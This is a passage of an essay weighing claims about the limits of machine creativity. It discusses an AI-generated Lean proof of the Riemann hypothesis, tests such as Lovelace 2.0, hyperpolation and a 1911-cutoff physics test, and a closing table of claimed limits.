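De Toffoli and Duede give the most careful version of this complaint. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that made it true, and readers could then check the argument for themselves. They admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually defended these proofs by saying that each could in principle be turned into a complete formal proof, so people came to regard formal proofs as the ideal. Now that machines produce millions of lines of formal proofs, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may have to work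 out what they wanted from proofs.

The Lean code plainly gives people a good reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis without having to trust Alpöge or Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files on his university's computers and checking the result with two independent programs, which found no errors. He published his scripts so that others could repeat this. People still have to trust the checking programs and the hardware, but mathematicians also rely on theorems from other fields that they have never checked, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

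Alpöge's proof is valid although nobody can read it, and being readable does not make a proof valid. A 940-page manuscript by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, which people could read, failed to prove the same hypothesis. It appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement, in a draft that Masullo said was far from ready. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and they found that the whole proof depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

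The critics have a better case on the other question, whether a proof without an explanation has the value that a proof should have. Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. He thinks the last stage, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", is the most valuable. AI has sped up the first two stages enormously, but its explanations are often poor because they dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. Tao suggests that a proof no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

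Tao also sees a danger in explanations that are too smooth. A text that makes every step look equally easy is pleasant to read but teaches less. Human authors tend to slow down, apologise or change notation where they struggled, which shows readers where the difficulty lies. As a young man, Tao struggled through the papers of Jean Bourgain, a notoriously terse writer, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

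The Riemann proof was incomplete by Tao's standard on 20 November, but it has since come closer to meeting it. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, though it relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. A Google employee had Gemini, Google's AI model, write up the whole proof in 43 pages. Lausson (2026) reported on 30 November, in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*, that no mathematician had yet reviewed those pages. Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

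An unexplained proof is not necessarily less creative. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled his notebooks with formulas but very few proofs, and other mathematicians took most of a century to work out why the formulas hold. No one thinks Ramanujan was uncreative for this reason, or credits his formulas to the people who later proved them. If the Riemann code contains new ideas, as the Lean and Mathlib communities say it does, those ideas were there on 20 November, before anybody had understood them. The missing explanation limits what people had gained by that date, but it doesn't show a limit on what the machine can find.

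AI systems are drafting most of the explanations of the proofs, which suggests that machines can not only find proofs but also explain them. An inability to explain them would be a more serious limit, since explaining is creative work too. Nobody yet knows how good these explanations are.

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Häggström accuses the sceptics of changing the test every time a machine passes it. He imagines a colleague some years from now who watches AI build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun and says that AI has not yet done anything really intelligent, such as colonising the galaxy.

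The accusation of moving the goalposts is unfair to those who ask for understanding, because they set that standard before the proof appeared. Cutts reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said a year before the proof that he would not consider a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a proof at all. Tao, in an essay from August, quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they have no quota of theorems to fill.

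Tao's essay also explains why a fair-minded person might change a test after a machine passes it. In the past, solving a hard problem nearly always meant inventing a new technique, which then attracted students and entered textbooks. Solving problems was therefore a good sign that these other things were happening too, but it can stop being one once someone optimises for it directly. Similarly, if a school teaches only past exam papers, its pupils may get excellent marks while learning little. Their parents can then fairly ask for a different exam, but they have to say what it is and accept the result if the pupils pass.

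Häggström's colleague proposed a test for machines, which was to ask a question as good as Riemann's, but no machine could have passed it by 2026. It is still unknown whether machines can ask good questions, and the famous successes can't settle this because people chose the problems. The limited evidence comes from less famous results. In a modest example from August, Claude was told to prove one thing and came back with a theorem about something else, which its human collaborators thought worth publishing.

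*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, ended his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians by predicting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. His prediction covered proposing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as finding proofs.

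## Tests that could settle the remaining claims

To check Tsimerman's prediction, researchers must first decide what would count as a superhuman conjecture or definition. Most claims that machines cannot be truly original have the same problem, and since 2001 several researchers have proposed tests to deal with it.

### The Lovelace Tests

The oldest is the Lovelace Test, which Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They thought that Turing's test encouraged programmers to trick people, so their own test depends on how well the designers understand what their machine did. As Riedl (2014) explains in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, a machine passes if:

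- it produces some output;
- it can repeat the process that led to the output, so the output was not a hardware fluke;
- its designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

Neural networks seem to pass this test too easily. Engineers cannot say in detail how a network recognises a cat, so if an explanation has to be detailed, ordinary photo-sorting software passes. If describing the training and the arithmetic is enough, nothing passes. Riedl reports the complaint that the test is unbeatable, because anyone able to build the machine could eventually work out what it did, or at least what data it must have learned from. There may be a sensible standard in between, but the result would still depend on how much people know about the machine. If researchers discovered in 2030 how a model had found a proof in 2026, the model would stop passing,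 even though neither the proof nor the way the model found it had changed.

In the Mind Matters interview *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord accepts that black boxes meet the third condition but says this is not enough. He says AlphaGo does not count because people can define perfect play in Go and know that an algorithm for it exists, whereas nobody has an algorithm for writing sentences like Flannery O'Connor's. He would take notice if a machine wrote a novel "of the right sort" and checks showed that nobody had stored any of it beforehand.

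His reason for excluding AlphaGo is too broad. A program that goes through every possible proof in order of length will eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one, so an algorithm for finding proofs has existed for decades, though it is hopelessly slow. By his reasoning, no machine's proof could count as original, however hard it was to find, and it is unclear why a mathematician's proof would. The novel he proposes is a better test because he named it in advance, though the phrase "of the right sort" leaves him plenty of room to reject a candidate.

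Riedl's revision, Lovelace 2.0, does not depend on whether anyone can explain the machine's output. A human judge chooses a type of work and a set of requirements. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl and a talking cat must save the world. The machine passes the round if the judge agrees that the result is the chosen type of work and meets every requirement. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge adds one requirement each round until the machine fails. The machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across judges, so a machine that passes 3, 7 and 8 rounds with three judges scores 6.

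In 2014 no story generator could do this, partly because most needed somebody to describe the story's world first. Today's language models can easily write the story about the cat, which is good evidence against the view that machines can't handle open-ended requests. But Riedl asks only for work at the level of an unskilled amateur and ignores its artistic quality. The referee would have to veto a request for a story in a style that nobody has ever used, because an average person couldn't meet it. The test therefore can't detect transformational creativity.

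Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, ran a test closer to Turing's original idea. She showed 46 Polish master's students pictures by people and by OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and under some conditions they could tell them apart no better than chance. The students saw only five pairs and three single pictures, and most of the AI pictures were ones OpenAI had chosen to post on social media. Like the EMI concerts, this shows that some machine-made works can pass for human ones, which hardly anyone still disputes.

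### Examples on a line, answers off it

Franceschelli and Musolesi's claim that language models can't transform a field rests on an idea from Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. Suppose somebody has measured the height of the ground at several points along a straight road. Estimating the height between two of these points is interpolation, and estimating it further along the road is extrapolation. Estimating the height of the land beside the road is *hyperpolation*, Ord's term for estimating in a direction in which the measured points do not vary.

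Ord defines the three using weighted averages. Take two examples at the points (0, 0) and (2, 0):

- The point (1, 0) is half of each, so reaching it is interpolation.
- The point (4, 0) is twice the second example minus the first. The weights, 2 and −1, still add up to one, but one of them is negative, so this is extrapolation.
- No weights that add up to one give (1, 1), so reaching it is hyperpolation.

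Examples from the line sometimes contain a clue about places off it. Suppose that along the line *y* = 1 the heights follow the curve √(*x*² + 1). If the 1 stands for *y*², the curve is a slice through the surface √(*x*² + *y*²), which is a cone. The cone's height at the point (3, 4) is 5. The surface √(*x*² + 1), which doesn't depend on *y*, also fits the examples, but its height there is about 3.2. The examples can't rule out either surface, but the cone is simpler in one respect, because its formula has no unexplained 1. People make this kind of inference when they see the curved edge of a patch of lamplight on a wall and picture the whole cone of light.

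Franceschelli and Musolesi say that agent systems interpolate and extrapolate but do "not yet" hyperpolate, and that transforming a field requires hyperpolation. They mention a possible test that psychologists first gave to people. Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, asked 33 people to predict the length of one bar from the lengths of two others. (This is Christopher Lucas, not the J. R. Lucas who argued from Gödel's theorem.) If the two given lengths are plotted as a point on a graph, all 40 training examples fall on one straight line, while the test questions cover the whole graph.

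People did well when the rule was simple, with an average error of 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was the longer of the two bars. When the psychologists rotated the same pattern, so that the answer was the larger of *x* and 1 − *y*, the error rose to 0.130 and many people were confused. So people can leave the line, but mostly when the examples fit a rule that comes naturally to them.

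A computer program made similar predictions. It started with a list of possible rules, including the longer bar, the difference and the product, and gave more weight to rules that fitted the examples. This shows that some programs can hyperpolate. A defender of the claim can correctly point out that the program only chose among rules the researchers gave it, but the people's results suggest that they were doing much the same with rules they already had.

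The test is much harder to apply to a language model, because somebody has to say what the dimensions are. Three examples that do not lie on one line span a flat map, so no other point on the map counts as hyperpolation. A model trained on trillions of words has examples in an enormous number of directions. Ord suggests treating the examples as lying on a curved surface within a larger space, much as all mobile phones lie close to the surface of the Earth. But nobody knows the shape of the surface that contains all human writing, so nobody can say whether a new poem is off it. Franceschelli and Musolesi admit that designing such tests for real fields would take a great deal of creativity.

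The simpler claim that AI *only* interpolates is false, taken literally. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that in high-dimensional spaces a new point almost never lies between the examples, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten examples and one measurement, a new case from the same source has a 9 in 11 chance of falling within their range. With 100 unrelated measurements, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is about two in a billion. Even an ordinary new photograph therefore lies outside the earlier examples in this sense, so lying outside them is little evidence of creativity.

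Ord's evidence against AI was that in 2024 no general-purpose model seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science. That evidence no longer holds. Franceschelli and Musolesi can still say that proofs are only extrapolation, as they say of a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 found by spotting a pattern. But they name things that would change their minds, such as a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a new non-Euclidean geometry. These are better tests than the geometric one, although people would have to agree on how new something must be to count.

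Ord also explains how evolution moved beyond the space of existing organisms. Mutations can produce any sequence of DNA, however strange the resulting creature, and the environment then tests it. A language model can likewise produce almost any text, so the remaining problem is to test whether the strange texts are any good.

### A model that has read nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that avoids arguments about dimensions. He would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence, which he now expects within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects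 AGI Within Three Years*. 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the system has to match Einstein's 1905 papers.

The proposal is clever because it deals with a problem that makes most claims of originality hard to check. Albalak and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to confirm that an idea is new to history, except in cases such as open conjectures. Mossel complains in *The Refutability Gap* that outsiders can't search the companies' training data to see whether a "new" result was already there. If a model is trained only on an old collection of texts that anyone can search, general relativity is new to the model, and experts already know the theory is correct.

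Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind predicts that a language model would fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he distinguishes *abduction*, which invents an explanation, from *deduction*, which works out what follows from given assumptions, and *induction*, which finds patterns in data. The Decoder reports that he accepts that models can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. He denies that they can invent an explanation that no one has yet put into words.

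Zahavy argues that hardly any data pointed to general relativity. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, as Newton's theory assumed. The main anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree a century, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce, and might have added Vulcan rather than replace Newton's theory. He concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to general relativity, and suggests that systems able to simulate the physical world might manage it.

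This is a good argument against the idea that Einstein was fitting a curve to data, but a language model would learn from more than the planets' positions. It would also read physicists' arguments about them, and Zahavy thinks an AI could notice from such writings that Newton's gravity clashed with the theory of electromagnetism. It would then have to propose replacements, which it could check in two ways. A new theory had to agree with Newton's when gravity is weak, and a good one would explain Mercury's drift. Einstein used both checks. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that these failed the Newtonian check, and in November 1915 he found that his new equations gave the right orbit for Mercury. Zahavy has not shown that a language model couldn't find the theory, though it is still unknown whether one could.

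The cutoff date matters too, because Einstein had his idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, and a model trained on physics up to 1911 would already have it. The model would still need the idea that gravity is a curvature of space and time, which Einstein reached in 1912. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity if given all of Einstein's assumptions, so a cutoff of 1906 would test his claim more severely.

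### Leaks, scarce text and what a failure would mean

In December 2025 Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on text from before particular dates, the earliest being 1913. They built the models to help researchers explore how people thought in the past, not to rediscover physics. No laboratory had announced success at Hassabis's test by early December 2026.

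There isn't much old text. Each Ranke model was trained on about 80 billion tokens, whereas the Chinese company Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, 450 times as many. A dated model might fail to find general relativity simply because it had never become good at physics. Researchers could check this by giving it university physics exams from before 1911. They could also train it on mathematics with a proof checker, as long as they didn't steer it towards the geometry of curved spaces that Einstein needed.

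Later knowledge can also leak in. A book from 1890 may survive only in a 1960 edition with a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a scanned journal. If 99.99 per cent of the dates in a collection of 100 million documents are right, 10,000 are wrong, and one page about curved space-time could spoil the experiment. The people running the test know the answer and can leak it too. They supply the key idea if they ask the model whether gravity might be geometry, and they do the judging if they pick out Einstein's theory from 10,000 that the model proposes. The model should therefore have to choose its own best theory, in response to a question that a physicist of 1911 could have asked.

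A clean success by a language model would refute Zahavy's claim and would be hard to reconcile with Franceschelli and Musolesi's. Failure would show much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory. A test using a hundred later discoveries of varying difficulty would be more informative. If models of several designs kept finding the discoveries that followed from existing concepts, but never one that needed a new concept, that would be real evidence of a weakness in language models, though it would not show that the weakness was permanent.

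### Asking good questions and judging ideas

Einstein also chose the problem, and many people now see choosing problems as the part of research that remains human. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that after November's proofs, human researchers "still set the agenda". This describes how people use AI at present, and a company that gives a model 4,000 problems learns nothing about which problems the model would have chosen.

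In a fair test, models and mathematicians would write research questions, and the organizers would publish them together without names. After five years, they would count how many of each group's questions had led to work that experts valued. This test would not unfairly expect a machine to produce another Riemann hypothesis within months, but it is slow. A quicker test would check whether a model trained only on text up to 2015 produces questions that mathematicians raised over the next ten years. It would miss good questions that nobody has thought of yet, and, as in Hassabis's test, later text could leak into the training data.

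Knowing which questions are worth years of work is harder than producing them, since anyone can ask whether a theorem still holds with one condition removed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested a similar kind of judgement by giving models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. In Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

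The best model matched the experts on about 55 pairs, while guessing would match them on 46 on average. A guesser would get 55 or more about 4 per cent of the time, and among ten independent guessers, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in three. So even the best result may be partly luck. The gap of about 16 pairs between that model and the humans is harder to attribute to luck. The rerun also suggests that models do not automatically get better at this task as they get better at mathematics.

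However, a judge can agree with experts and still be wrong. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas that experts had rated, many of the rankings reversed. A perfect judge of research would therefore disagree with the experts fairly often, and might score badly on TASTE. Carrying out both proposals in each pair would show which is better, which is expensive with human researchers but is becoming cheaper with AI agents.

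### Claims that no work could refute

Some claimed limits concern the maker rather than the work, so no poem or proof a machine produces could count against them. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing replied that a machine could give us as much reason to think it had a mind as other people do, for instance by answering questions in the right way.

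Turing's reply is weaker for language models, because they have learned from millions of descriptions of grief and could describe it convincingly whether or not they felt any. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner suggested a way round this that resembles the 1911 test, which is to keep a machine from learning anything about consciousness and see whether it comes up with the idea by itself. Leaks would be an even worse problem here, because ordinary language is full of words for feelings. A machine that never raised the subject might still feel something, as babies presumably do.

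The table includes claims that events have already refuted as well as those that remain open.

| Claimed limit | Machines it covers | What would count against it | Could any observation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minds can prove things that no program can (Lucas, Penrose) | Every digital computer | For Penrose's physics, a brain emulation that did mathematics as well as the original person | Only indirectly, since some program could print any finite list of proofs |
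| Only living things can create (Roli and colleagues, Jaeger) | Every digital computer, but not artificial cells | An emulated novelist that kept writing good, original novels | Yes, about what it writes; no, about whether its goals are its own |
| Creating requires agency, curiosity or experience | Any machine that lacks them | Evidence that a machine has them | No work could; evidence about consciousness might, but nobody has an agreed test |
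| The credit always belongs to people | Any machine | A good idea that its makers and training text did not supply | Yes, if credit means finding the idea; no, if it means deserving praise |
| Training cannot produce human-like behaviour (van Rooij and colleagues) | Any system trained in a feasible time | A trained model that acts like a person in long and varied situations | Yes, for situations of any given length |
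| AI creativity stops at amateur level (Cropley) | Language models | Work that professionals had tried and failed to do | Yes, and the proofs of 2026 did |
| AI cannot step outside its examples (Franceschelli and Musolesi) | Language models and agents built on them, as they are now | A new artistic style, geometry or programming paradigm | Yes, if people agree beforehand what is new enough |
| AI cannot invent a new kind of explanation (Zahavy) | Language models that cannot simulate the physical world | General relativity from a model that had read nothing later than 1906 | Yes, if no later knowledge leaks in |
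| AI cannot ask good questions or judge ideas | Usually today's models | Success in blind comparisons with experts, checked against how the research turns out | Yes, though it may take years |
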